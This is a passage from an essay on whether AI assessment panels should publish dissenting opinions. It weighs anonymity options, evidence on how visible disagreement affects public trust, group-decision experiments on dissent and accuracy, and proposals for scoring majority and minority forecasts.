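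An editor can disguise the style of a dissenting opinion, and several dissenters can submit one text together. But removing every clue to a dissenter's identity may also remove the specialist example that made the objection convincing. A specialist who wants to stay anonymous may have to find a co-author from another field.

Anonymity also offers little protection inside the panel, where colleagues usually know who objected during the discussion. *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) treats a member's reputation among fellow members separately from other reputations for this reason. A junior member who mainly fears a famous co-chair needs a private ballot before the discussion, because leaving her name off the published report won't help.

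**Optional signatures.** Readers will draw conclusions from whether a dissenter signs, even though giving dissenters the choice seems fair. Members with no conflicts of interest can sign with little risk, so readers may suspect that anyone who doesn't sign has something to hide. Members with minor conflicts will then sign to avoid being confused with those who have serious ones. Eventually, only members with the most serious conflicts and those whom signing would put in real danger will stay anonymous. An employer can also insist on a signature as proof that the employee objected.

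An outside monitor could instead decide whether a dissenter stays anonymous. The member would explain in confidence why signing was dangerous, and the monitor would grant anonymity only for a specific risk. The monitor could also add a line to the opinion confirming that the member had no financial interest in the finding. This is better than leaving the choice to the dissenter, but members would have to trust the monitor with information that could hurt them.

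**Delayed naming.** A panel could publish a dissent unsigned and name its author five years later. If a member of the UN Panel dissented from the May 2027 report, the panel would publish the member's name in May 2032. Any second consecutive term would have ended that February, so the dissent could not affect the member's reappointment. By then, readers could also check who had been right about many of the disputed forecasts.

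Yet FOMC members changed how they spoke even though their words would stay private for five years. People care about their reputations for longer than that, and they can't be sure who will govern their country when their names are released. The delay also means that a government deciding in 2027 how seriously to take an objection wouldn't know if its author worked for an AI company.

The panel could keep dissenters' names permanently sealed but let an independent auditor see them. The auditor could confirm that the dissenters are panel members, check their declarations of interest and look for suspicious patterns, such as employees of one company always objecting together. The public would see the auditor's findings but not the names. This fails if the auditor works for someone the dissenters fear, so neither a government nor the UN office that supports the panel should fill the role.

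Someone may also open a sealed record later, as FOMC members learned in 1993. A panel that promises secrecy should therefore decide in advance who can open the record and when the auditor must destroy the names. Destroying them after a few years would protect dissenters from a future government, but it would also prevent anyone from checking an individual's track record over a longer period.

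## How visible disagreement affects trust in a report

Whether or not Osei and Lind sign their opinion, readers will learn that the panel was split, and some of the other eight may fear that governments will ignore the finding. At the launch of the UN Panel's July report, Ressa told reporters that careful, hedged warnings are "quiet by nature" and that "quiet loses to loud", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. She was talking about misinformation, but a published dissent would presumably make a warning even quieter. Experiments on public opinion partly support this fear, although most are about climate change or other environmental problems.

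### Belief, trust and support for action

Published disagreement can affect three things, and people often call all of them "trust":

- *belief in the finding*, meaning whether a reader thinks the claim is true;
- *trust in the body*, meaning whether the reader expects the panel's other claims to be sound and honestly reported;
- *support for action*, meaning whether the reader wants a government to do something.

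Visible disagreement can affect a reader's confidence in a finding, trust in the report and willingness to act in different ways. In the earlier example, 26 of 40 members thought current safeguards would probably fail to contain a highly autonomous AI system. A minister who sees that figure may be less sure of the danger than if the panel had issued an unqualified warning. But she may trust the rest of the report more, because the panel disclosed a split it could have hidden. She may still order precautions, since 65% of the experts are worried.

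In a survey experiment on climate change, respondents who learned the exact extent of scientific agreement became more likely to believe that climate change was under way and that people had caused it. Their views on the need for policy decisions and their willingness to donate money did not change. Even if a panel convinces more people by presenting a united front, it may therefore prompt no more action.

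Trust in the panel is harder to study, because it builds over several reports, while a survey experiment usually lasts a few minutes. Agreement also affects what people think of the scientists. Someone who hears that nearly all experts agree might conclude that the evidence is overwhelming, or that the experts are afraid to contradict each other.

### What a small minority does to public support

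*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) describes a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans that varied the level of scientific agreement respondents heard about. Hearing of even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. The effect did not vary with respondents' socioeconomic characteristics. Support was highest among respondents who were told nothing about the scientific debate.

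These respondents were probably not just counting the scientists on each side. Suppose 100 scientists judge a claim independently, each is right 60% of the time, and the claim is as likely to be true as false beforehand. If they split 95 to 5, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5⁹⁰, or about 7 quadrillion to 1, so the five dissenters should make no practical difference. People who change their minds because of the dissenters may be treating any dissent as a sign that the question is still open, or may suspect that the five noticed something the others missed.

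Aklin and Urpelainen infer that the public assumes a very high degree of consensus unless told otherwise. That is hard to reconcile with surveys in six European countries, where people's estimates of the scientific consensus on human-caused climate change ranged from 65% in the United Kingdom to 71% in Ireland. Perhaps most people have no view on how far scientists agree until someone asks them, and then they guess. If so, respondents who heard nothing about a debate made no assumption about consensus because they weren't thinking about disagreement among scientists, and any mention of a minority would have drawn their attention to it.

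Telling Americans that scientists agree climate change is real and human-caused increases their belief in it, their worry and their support for public action, according to *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). This seems to contradict Aklin and Urpelainen's finding that support is highest when people hear nothing about whether scientists agree. The wording may explain the difference, since "97% agree" draws attention to the majority and "a few scientists disagree" to the minority, even though both can describe the same split.

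Researchers also disagree about how messages about scientific consensus work. In the *gateway belief model*, a message first changes how many scientists people think agree, then people's own beliefs, and then their support for policy. The effect can shrink at each step. If each step passed on a third of the change, an 18-point rise in perceived agreement would raise belief by six points and support by two. Landrum and Slater call the influence of these messages on public opinion hotly debated. Critics have challenged the statistical methods behind the model and the conclusions its supporters draw from them, and some researchers have failed to replicate the results.

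Surveys without an experiment are weaker evidence. Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011) found in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions* that Americans who believe scientists agree are more likely to support climate policy. But people who dislike a policy for other reasons, such as its cost, may find it convenient to believe that scientists are divided, so the survey alone can't establish whether the belief or the policy view came first.

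The most important result for a panel on AI is that even a small dissenting minority reduces support. This implies that cutting visible dissent from 14 members to four would gain the panel very little. Visible dissent would have to almost disappear to make a difference, and on many questions about AI a panel could achieve that only by misreporting its members' views or by agreeing on a sentence too weak for anyone to object to.

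### Does authority depend on speaking with one voice?

Supporters of a single voice argue that governments need a stable foundation for policy. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, write that consensus provides one and clarifies the state of knowledge. They think AI lacks such a foundation, so attempts to make the technology serve the public are liable to be undone and restarted. Ressa made a more political version of the argument in July, when she said she hoped the report would bring UN member states "together to the same reality" and that if 40 strangers could hold a common position, governments could too.

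The argument is strong when the agreement comes from the evidence. Velasco and colleagues cite genetically modified crops, where decades of studies in toxicology, epidemiology and agricultural science converged on the view that approved crops were no riskier to health than conventional ones. Public debate then largely moved on from safety to ethics and economics. But a panel can also reach agreement by changing "will" to "may" late in a negotiation. Everyone can then sign the sentence, but the panel has no new evidence, and a policy based on that wording will be no more stable if the dissenters turn out to be right.

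In *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, Beatty and Moore (2010) argue that a scientific group's conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it and does not need unanimous support. They also argue that deliberation is better when it includes a minority that the others cannot simply dismiss. Requiring a panel to be unanimous or nearly so would pressure members to stop arguing too early and to hide any remaining arguments. The public would then know less about how the panel reached its conclusion, and Beatty and Moore consider such openness crucial to the authority of science in a democracy.

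They recommend what they call *deliberative acceptance*. It builds on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint acceptance, in which members of a group can together let a claim stand as the group's position. The agreement is partly about the claim and partly about the procedure. In the panel of ten, Osei and Lind could accept "will" as the panel's position because they had a fair hearing and lost, while the report states that two members still disagree. All ten would then agree that the report describes their views accurately.

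### When agreement is credible

A numerical example shows why the possibility of dissent can make agreement more convincing. Suppose a finding is as likely to be true as false. An open panel has 40 members who are free to dissent. It is unanimous 40% of the time when the finding is true and 5% of the time when it is false. It splits 35 to 5 in favour 30% of the time when the finding is true and 10% of the time when it is false. A closed panel suppresses dissent, so it always looks unanimous.

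| What the reader sees | Chance that the finding is true |
|---|---|
| Unanimity, from a panel that is as likely to be closed as open | 57% |
| Unanimity, from a panel that has a 5% chance of being closed | 82% |
| Unanimity, from a panel known to be open | 89% |
| A published 35–5 split | 75% |

A suspicious reader, who thinks the panel may well be closed, is 75% confident in the finding after a published split but only 57% confident after apparent unanimity. A trusting reader is also 75% confident after a split, but 82% confident after unanimity. So publishing a dissent can raise or lower belief in the same finding, depending on how much readers already trust the panel. It also proves that the panel is open, which makes its next unanimous finding more credible to both readers. These percentages rest on invented figures, and different figures would change the size of the effects and how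 suspicious a reader must be to find the split more convincing. The pattern holds whenever a split in favour of a finding is evidence that it is true and unanimity on an open panel is stronger evidence.

Aklin and Urpelainen's respondents behaved like trusting readers, since learning about dissent reduced their support. Their experiment could not test whether the same people would later give more weight to a unanimous report from scientists who had admitted disagreeing before. A fairer test of Beatty and Moore's argument would give one group a report that included a dissent, the reasons for it and an account of the procedure. Another group would get the same report without all three. A few weeks later, both groups would read a unanimous report from the same panel and say how much they believed it.

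Experiments can't settle the whole dispute, because Beatty and Moore are mainly making a claim about what people *should* accept as authoritative. If the public abandons a well-supported finding because of a few dissenters, Beatty and Moore could reply that the public is wrong. That is a fair philosophical reply, but it does little to help a health minister who needs the public to act on the finding during an epidemic. A panel needs people to accept its findings as well as to get them right.

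Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, is more sceptical of consensus than Beatty and Moore. She points to many historical cases in which science progressed without it, and concludes that consensus has no special status as a sign of rationality, progress or truth. But while researchers can pursue rival theories at the same time, a government has to choose one set of rules for AI agents, so it would want to know which theory has more support even if the question is unsettled. Miller, who reviews this debate, asks when outsiders may legitimately infer that a shared view rests on knowledge. That seems a better question for a panel's readers than whether its members agree. Readers can answer it only if the panel explains how its members came to agree, for instance whether they worked from separate evidence or had all read the same company's data.

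### Ministers and officials

All these experiments sampled the general public, while the AI panels write mainly for governments. Officials who work on AI will often read more than a headline, and can ask a scientific adviser whether the five dissenters have a point. They also deal with the same panel year after year, so they have more reason than a survey respondent to care whether it reports disagreements honestly. Publishing a dissent therefore probably causes a smaller immediate loss of belief among these officials than among the public, and a larger gain in trust. This is uncertain, because ministers may be too busy to read more of the report than the average voter does.

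Public reactions still affect ministers indirectly. Millner and Ollivier (2015) argue that politicians are unlikely to be able to support policies that conflict with the worldview of most voters, and that worldview can change quickly. They report that the share of Americans who believed the climate had been warming over the past few decades fell from 78% in July 2006 to 57% in October 2009, although scientists' basic understanding hadn't changed nearly as much. The IPCC published its 2007 assessment during this period, with a summary that governments had approved by consensus. Belief might have fallen further without it, but a united scientific view clearly wasn't enough to keep public opinion steady.

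A minister may also have made up her mind before opening the report. If she doesn't want to regulate, she can use the 14 of 40 experts who disagree as an excuse, and if she does, she can cite the other 26. Without the numbers, she would have to find another excuse, such as the cost of regulation or the finding's vague wording. Publishing the split makes her argument easier to check, because an opponent can ask why she sided with 14 experts against 26.

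The disagreement is useful to a minister who hasn't decided. Bengio told reporters in July that decision-makers need policies that work under several scenarios, from AI progress that flattens out to progress that speeds up as AI systems take over more AI research. He described himself as agnostic between forecasts. A minister can follow that advice only if the report describes the scenarios and how seriously the experts take each one. A sentence that compromises between them would lead her to prepare for a single future that few of the panel's members may expect.

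Governments that take part in an assessment may also trust it more if they can record an objection. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) presents its dissenting footnotes as part of an effort to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The UK government said that highlighting "uncertainty, consensus or dissent" in the International AI Safety Report promotes transparency. The Initiative and the government evidently both expected officials to see published dissent as a strength. Neither tested this, but they know officials better than anyone who has only surveyed the public.

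### When interested parties use dissent

The most serious practical objection to publishing dissent is that people who want to block action will exploit it. Organised opponents of climate legislation tried to undermine public support by persuading people that climate scientists widely disagreed, according to research that Ding and colleagues cite. Landrum and Slater mention a 2015 book, *Why Scientists Disagree about Climate Change*, funded by the Heartland Institute, an American think tank. A company that wants to avoid new rules on AI agents could quote Osei and Lind's 60-word opinion in an advertisement and leave out the other eight members' reply.

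Opponents of climate policy did not need a dissent from the IPCC and looked for doubters elsewhere. Opponents of AI policy would find doubters more easily, because experts are divided on many questions about AI. If a panel hid its own split, a company could still quote critics, but it couldn't call them members of the panel. That limit still matters, since a dissenting UN expert makes a better headline than a dissenting professor.

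A unanimous finding is also vulnerable, because an opponent who can't find a dissenter can still attack the scientists' motives. In a survey experiment with 1,329 Americans in July 2014, politicisation undermined the effect of a statement about scientific consensus on climate change for nearly everyone with a party allegiance. If the panel has no record of its members disagreeing in public, it will have a harder time answering the accusation that they are all following the same political line.

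Companies can exploit other parts of a report besides the dissent. Salvaggio argues that warnings about existential risk work as free advertising for AI companies because they make the product sound extremely powerful. If he is right, some companies may be happy to quote the majority. A warning about agents could also hurt one company and help a competitor that sells security software. A panel would find it very difficult to word its findings so that nobody could profit from them.

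A better defence is to make selective quotation easy to expose. A joint statement of what both sides accept would help. If a company quoted Osei to suggest that AI agents are nothing to worry about, a journalist could reply that he had accepted that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Osei could also object publicly if he had signed the opinion, whereas an anonymous dissenter would have to give up anonymity to do so.

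### The risk of hiding dissent

Hidden dissent may come out later, and people will then ask what else the panel concealed. Suppose that publishing a split lowers public trust in a panel by 10 points on a 100-point scale, while hiding it lowers trust by 40 points if it leaks and not at all if it stays secret. Hiding the split then loses less trust on average only if the chance of a leak is below 25%. If all 40 panel members know about the split, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, the chance of a leak is 33% in the first year and 70% over a three-year term.

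The conclusion depends on how much a leak would reduce trust, which no experiment described here measured. If a leak lowered trust by only 20 points, hiding disagreement would be the better choice over a year but not over the whole term. The IPCC's experience after the Himalayan glacier error suggests that the larger figure is plausible, because its reputation suffered out of proportion to the mistake. However, that case involved an error and a slow correction, and people may be more forgiving of scientists who kept a disagreement private.

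A hidden minor objection held by two members is less likely to become public than a major one held by 14, because fewer people care enough to talk about it. A panel could reasonably leave small disagreements about wording out of the report. Disagreements over main findings, with many members on each side, are the most worth publishing and also the most likely to come out anyway.

Members can also reveal a disagreement without meaning to. Reporters who heard Barral and Bengio discuss catastrophic risk in September could tell that the two had different priorities. A panel whose members speak to the press will find it hard to claim that they all agree. A journalist who notices a difference will describe it in her own words if the panel hasn't published its own description.

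### How people received the UN Panel's July report

The UN Panel's July report is a small test of what happens when a panel mostly presents a united view. News coverage largely repeated the panel's message as presented. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters summary that attributed the report to "40 leading scientists and experts" and listed nine points from it, without mentioning any disagreement among the experts. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in China, put "consensus" first in its subtitle.

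Ten journalists asked questions at the launch, and none asked whether members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had disagreed. They were more interested in what governments should do. Al Jazeera's reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to check new models before release. A reporter from the news agency AFP asked whether a panel that cannot make recommendations would repeat the early IPCC's failure to bring about action. Ressa had already told them that the report contained "the minimum we all agree on", which may have discouraged questions about disagreement. They still had good reason to ask, because the panel claims only "broad consensus" in its disclaimer.

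Specialists were harder to satisfy, but most of their criticism was not about disagreement. Only two of the five recommendations from Tucker and colleagues deal mainly with it, those on a written method for reaching conclusions and on competing views. The other three concern meeting records, members' interests, funding and the secretariat. Tucker and colleagues expected disagreement among 40 members from different disciplines and regions, and called it "not a defect to be managed away", but they objected that readers couldn't see it.

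Their other criticisms were about framing and independence. They thought the panel gave too little credit to existing laws, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. They also found it awkward that a panel warning about concentrated power takes money from three rich governments and the Omidyar Network, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, noted underneath that it had also received Omidyar Network money. Ahmed's September investigation into the panel's ties to AI companies' funders also concerned independence.

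Salvaggio mainly criticised the definition of AI, but he partly blamed the search for consensus. In his view, a panel that aims for consensus and scientific neutrality cannot name the real conflicts between the AI industry and the people it harms, so it settles for a balance between "enormous benefits" and "considerable risks". A minority opinion could have named those conflicts, though he asks for a different main text, not a dissent. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* accepts some of the panel's observations about countries that depend on foreign AI but disagrees on policy, criticising the idea of a UN-facilitated Global AI Fund as a response.

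This reception fits the example with trusting and suspicious readers. Most reporters took the panel's agreement at face value, while researchers who study AI governance wanted to know how the panel had reached it. But the case doesn't show how either group would have reacted to a published dissent, because there wasn't one. It also provides little evidence about governments, whose officials rarely publish what they think of a report.

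The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more open about gaps in the evidence than about differences between its members. Near the end of the report, it lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and the risk that terrorists will use it to make biological weapons. Thin evidence is easier to admit than a split, because all 40 members can agree that the evidence is thin. One of the ten reporters asked about these gaps, but the Reuters summary's nine points include none of the seven. The panel has put the full report online only in English and French. Officials who rely on Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish get only the executive summary, which doesn't include the list.

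The people who present a report may also explain a disagreement differently from the text. At the launch, Bengio said that economists typically reach different conclusions about AI because they disagree about where the technology will go, but the report attributes the spread of economic forecasts to different assumptions about adoption and the creation of new tasks. Bengio was answering a reporter's question and may have had other economists in mind. Still, a finance ministry that relied on his answer might fund better forecasts of AI progress, while one that relied on the report might fund research on how firms adopt AI and what new tasks it creates.

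## How dissent affects the accuracy of findings

Publishing disagreements may raise or lower trust in a panel, but governments also need its findings to be right. Protecting Osei and Lind's right to object could improve the report even when they are wrong, if they make the other eight think harder. Psychologists have tested this idea on small groups. There is much less evidence from real assessments, partly because panels publish few claims that anyone can check later.

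### Groups that start out divided

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) asked 135 groups of three students to unanimously choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad.

Each student saw only part of this information. In any one student's notes, C had three good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and two bad. The group could identify the best candidate only by pooling facts that individual members held, a situation psychologists call a *hidden profile*. The researchers first asked each student to choose a candidate, then used the answers to form groups that agreed or disagreed from the start.

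| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups | Share that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |

The groups in the second row did better than the united ones, even though every member began with a wrong answer. The divided groups (with or without a member who was right) talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the united groups, and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. One united group discovered that its members agreed and chose a candidate without mentioning any of the facts.

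The result is fragile, though. Only two of the 28 united groups found the best candidate, compared with 12 of the 46 in the second row. If one more united group had succeeded, the difference would not have been statistically significant (*p* would have been about 0.11 instead of 0.044). Garold Stasser and William Titus found no benefit in an earlier experiment, published in 1985, in which 12% of the groups meant to be divided found the best option, compared with 24% of those meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement indirectly, by handing out different information, and that at most 15 of their 57 groups ended up with the intended mix of opinions. There is stronger evidence that groups benefit from having one member who is right (*p* = 0.001).

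In groups of three, a single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split, with success rates of 44% and 43%. That is encouraging for a panel with only one or two doubters, but a panel of 40 can ignore one dissenter much more easily than a group of three can.

All of these groups had to reach a unanimous decision. The experiment therefore supports bringing disagreements into the open before the discussion, which a panel could do without publishing a minority opinion. A right to publish one might help indirectly, if members who know they can file an objection raise it earlier and argue for it longer, but the experiment did not test this.

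### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

When everyone on a panel agrees, the chair could ask one member to argue the opposite case. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that this works as well as real disagreement, and describes two experiments on the question in "How to Make the Best Decisions" (*Spirituality & Health*, 2018).

In the first experiment, people in groups of four decided how much compensation an injured person should get. They communicated only by computer, so the experimenters could script what each participant read from the others. Participants all favoured a low sum. Some then read arguments for a high sum from a person who seemed to believe them. Others read the same arguments from a person whom the experimenter had apparently asked to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides.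 Those who faced the devil's advocate mostly came up with more reasons for their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. In one version, everyone knew that the advocate really held the view she had been asked to argue. Participants discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed as many solutions as they could. The dissenter's comments were identical in every version, but only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. Nemeth argues that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they can't change that person's mind.

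Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations and found that real disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to stop members from looking only for information that supported their preference.

None of these three experiments measured whether people reached the right answer. Thinking of more ideas and searching more widely ought to help, but a group can consider both sides carefully and still be wrong. An assigned critic seems better than none, as Valacich and Schwenk note in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that groups in earlier research performed better with a devil's advocate than with methods that involved no conflict.

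A panel should therefore choose members and writing teams who really disagree. The chair of the International AI Safety Report, who picks the writers, could check before drafting starts whether the team for each contested chapter includes someone who holds the less popular view. If a brief is too urgent to recruit such a person, a devil's advocate is a reasonable fallback.

### Estimating alone before discussing

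Discussion can make a group more accurate, even though it violates the jury theorem's assumption that members judge independently. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) found this with a live audience of 5,180 people, who estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first had 20 seconds to write down each answer alone. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

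The average of four groups' agreed answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of 1,400 people's first guesses. A second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement, because on questions nobody had discussed, averages of second guesses were less than 3% better than averages of first guesses. In a smaller follow-up with 100 people, participants said they had relied mostly on sharing arguments and reasoning together, and less on averaging their numbers or deferring to confident members.

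Navajas and colleagues found that discussion made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups. Different groups therefore tended to make different mistakes, which partly cancelled out when the researchers combined the groups' answers. A single group's agreed answer, however, was no more accurate than the plain average of five people's first guesses.

Like that single group, most panels hold one discussion and produce one answer. The UN Panel split into seven groups for its July report, but each covered a different subject. For a few of its most important questions, the Panel could instead have four groups of ten discuss the same question separately and then compare their answers. If all four answers were close, that would be better evidence than agreement in one meeting of 40 people. The groups would still share many sources, so they could all make the same mistake.

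Panels on advanced AI have to judge questions whose answers nobody can look up yet, such as what AI agents will do in 2030. A study of Australia's Great Barrier Reef is closer to this work than a test on known facts, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people with varying levels of expertise to predict 14 future measurements, such as the number of stranded turtles and the density of a coral-eating starfish. The participants worked remotely in eight randomly assigned groups, using a variant of the Delphi method. Each gave a private best guess and a range, and could then discuss the answers before revising their own. The organisers averaged the final answers and scored them once the monitoring data were available.

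The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion improved both, partly because it exposed questions that people had read differently. Group members never had to agree. Hemming and colleagues object that IPCC policy calls for consensus when authors collect group judgments but gives little advice on how to reach it. They think this may have misled people into treating agreement as the goal. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the same procedure has helped experts predict which published findings other scientists will be able to replicate. That task is very similar to an assessment panel's job of deciding which studies to believe.

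### When disagreement makes a group worse

Disagreement among top managers about their firm's strategy, by contrast, appears to harm the organisation on balance. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018) reached this conclusion in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, which combined the results of 78 articles. They also concluded that such disagreement damages relationships between managers and disrupts how they exchange and use information.

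The difference may be partly due to what people were arguing about. The students who chose a pilot knew that one candidate was clearly the best, and each could win a music voucher if the group found that candidate, so they had no reason to hide a fact that hurt their favourite. Strategic disagreements are partly about what a firm should aim for, and an executive who loses the argument may also lose budget or influence. Poor results can also start arguments among managers, which makes cause and effect harder to separate in real firms.

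Members of an AI panel don't compete with each other for budgets, and many of their questions have right answers, even if nobody knows them yet. But some of the UN Panel's members have jobs or reputations at stake, and some of their disputes are about values. Dissent is likely to help most on narrow factual questions, such as whether a particular safety test measures what its developers claim. On broad questions, such as whether AI development is going well, it may only entrench members in their existing views.

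Politically divided people can still learn from each other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Becker and colleagues in which social influence made politically biased crowds more accurate and less polarised. It also cites 2023 work by Baccini and colleagues in which small groups were more likely than large ones to find the truth, although this depended on how biased their members were. Both results suggest that a panel of 40 should settle its hardest factual disputes in small mixed groups before the whole panel meets.

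These experiments lasted minutes or hours, apart from the Great Barrier Reef study, and most of the participants were not experts. Members of a real panel work together for months and learn who will object to what, so a dissenter who makes colleagues think at first may later only annoy them.

### Findings that panels leave out

If a panel leaves out whatever its members can't agree on, its report can be inaccurate even when every sentence in it is true. For example, the IPCC's 2007 sea-level projections omitted some ice-sheet losses that the panel could not quantify.

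In an invented example, scientists agree that well-understood processes will raise sea level by 20 to 60 centimetres, but disagree about whether faster ice loss will add nothing or as much as 50 centimetres. If the panel publishes "20 to 60 centimetres" and mentions the ice in a note, the range is correct for the processes it covers, but a town that treats 60 centimetres as the worst case may build its sea wall half a metre too low. The panel could instead print the disputed 50 centimetres beside the main range and report how many of its experts take that figure seriously.

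The omission also makes the projection hard to check. Suppose the sea rises by 70 centimetres, 15 of which come from the disputed ice loss. Critics will say the panel was wrong because 70 is outside its range, while defenders will say it was right because the processes it covered added 55, which is within it. Both arguments are reasonable, and the panel could have prevented the disagreement by also giving a range for the total rise.

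Critics of the IPCC think that such omissions bias its reports towards less dramatic findings. One good reason to expect this bias is that dramatic claims tend to be the most disputed, so a rule that requires wide agreement will remove more of them. Velasco and colleagues add that institutions have often rewarded certainty and discouraged open communication of risks.

Showing that the bias exists is harder. Critics can easily find warnings that a panel left out and that later came true, but they would also have to count the dramatic claims it left out that turned out to be false. Some caution also has causes other than the need for consensus. The experts who underestimated AI's progress on the FrontierMath test gave separate estimates and didn't have to agree.

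Numerical ranges would allow a fair test of whether a panel understates or overstates danger. If a panel gives 50 ranges and expects each to have an 80% chance of containing the truth, about five outcomes should fall above their ranges and about five below. If higher numbers meant more harm, and ten outcomes fell above their ranges and none below, the panel would have been understating the danger. An unbiased panel would have all ten misses fall above only about once in a thousand times, provided the outcomes were independent.

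### A report written by dissenters alone

In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a climate report written only by dissenters, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. It departs from the broad scientific consensus and questions how severe global warming is. Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked the five scientists who wrote it for a Climate Working Group, shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The report was part of the administration's effort to repeal the "endangerment finding", the government's long-standing determination that greenhouse gases threaten health.

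The group met at least 18 times in secret, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) alleged in its complaint against the department that officials did not disclose the group's existence until months after it started work. When a New York Times reporter asked one member about his role, he reportedly said only that he was an "unpaid person who's available to them if they need it".

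The case concerned whether the group was subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires groups advising federal agencies to work in the open. The administration argued that the group was exempt. In September 2025, Judge William Young ruled that the law did apply, but he refused to issue an injunction because he found no irreparable injury (Mealey's, *Mass. Federal Judge Rules ‘Secret’ Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA*, 2025). The Justice Department later stopped contesting the claim that the Energy Department had broken transparency rules, and Young ordered the Energy Department to hand over the group's records (E&E News, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). On 30 January 2026, he declared that the department had acted unlawfully. He found that the group had gone beyond exchanging facts and had given the department "substantive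 policy 'advice and recommendations'". The report stayed in the public record.

Young ruled on how the department set up and ran the group. His decision doesn't settle whether any particular finding in the report is right, because a committee's openness doesn't determine whether its findings are correct.

The case is also a poor test of dissent within a panel. The five disagreed with most of their field, but Wright chose them because they were sceptics, so they probably disagreed much less with one another. In that respect they resembled the students who all favoured the same wrong candidate, who had the shortest discussions and brought up the fewest facts.

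The secrecy makes the case even harder to interpret. Outside scientists could not attend the meetings or follow the work, so they had no chance to point out a mistake before publication. If the report contains errors, they might come from the authors' shared outlook, from the lack of open scrutiny or from both. To separate the two causes, one would have to compare four kinds of panel:

| | Open review of drafts | No open review |
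|---|---|---|
| Members disagree with each other | Errors face criticism from inside and outside | Errors face criticism only from inside |
| Members think alike | Errors face criticism only from outside | Errors face little criticism |

The Climate Working Group belongs in the bottom right corner, or close to it. We can't tell from its record what would have happened if the same five people had worked with 15 colleagues who disagreed with them and published their drafts for comment. They might have lost most of the arguments, but they might also have corrected an error the other 15 had overlooked. A minority opinion in a reviewed report gives dissenters that opportunity and lets the majority answer them in the same document.

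### Scoring the majority and the minority

Nobody can learn whether a panel's dissenters improve its accuracy unless the panel makes claims that turn out to be clearly right or wrong. The sentence "By 2030, AI agents will carry out month-long research projects without supervision" nearly meets this standard, but the panel would still have to name the test, define "carry out" and "supervision", set the exact date and decide in advance who would judge the result.

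Both sides would then give a probability. Suppose the eight say 80%, while Osei and Lind say 30%. A common measure for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If agents pass the test in time, the eight score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the two score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If agents fail, the eight score 0.64 and the two score 0.09. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they really believe rather than exaggerating.

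A panel can't tell from one question who has better judgment. Suppose a majority always says 70%, a minority always says 40%, and each event in fact has a 70% chance of happening. The minority will still get the better score on any single question 30% of the time. It will come out ahead 15% of the time over ten independent questions, and about 5% of the time over 20. A panel would therefore need at least 20 scored claims to judge its dissenters' accuracy with much confidence, and probably more, because many forecasts about AI depend on how fast the technology improves and will be right or wrong together.

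Members should also record their private estimates before the discussion, as participants in the Great Barrier Reef study did. The panel could then compare the scores of these estimates, the estimates after discussion and the published finding. If the estimates scored better after the discussion, the discussion had helped. If the published finding scored worse than the later estimates did on average, members had probably lost accuracy while negotiating the wording.

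Very few claims in the AI reports published since 2024 can be scored this way. Bengio and colleagues say that AI progress through 2030 could plausibly range from a plateau to dramatic acceleration. That range covers almost everything that could happen, so almost no outcome would prove the passage wrong. To make the 2026 edition more specific, they drew on new scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the outcome of one of those forecasts is already known.

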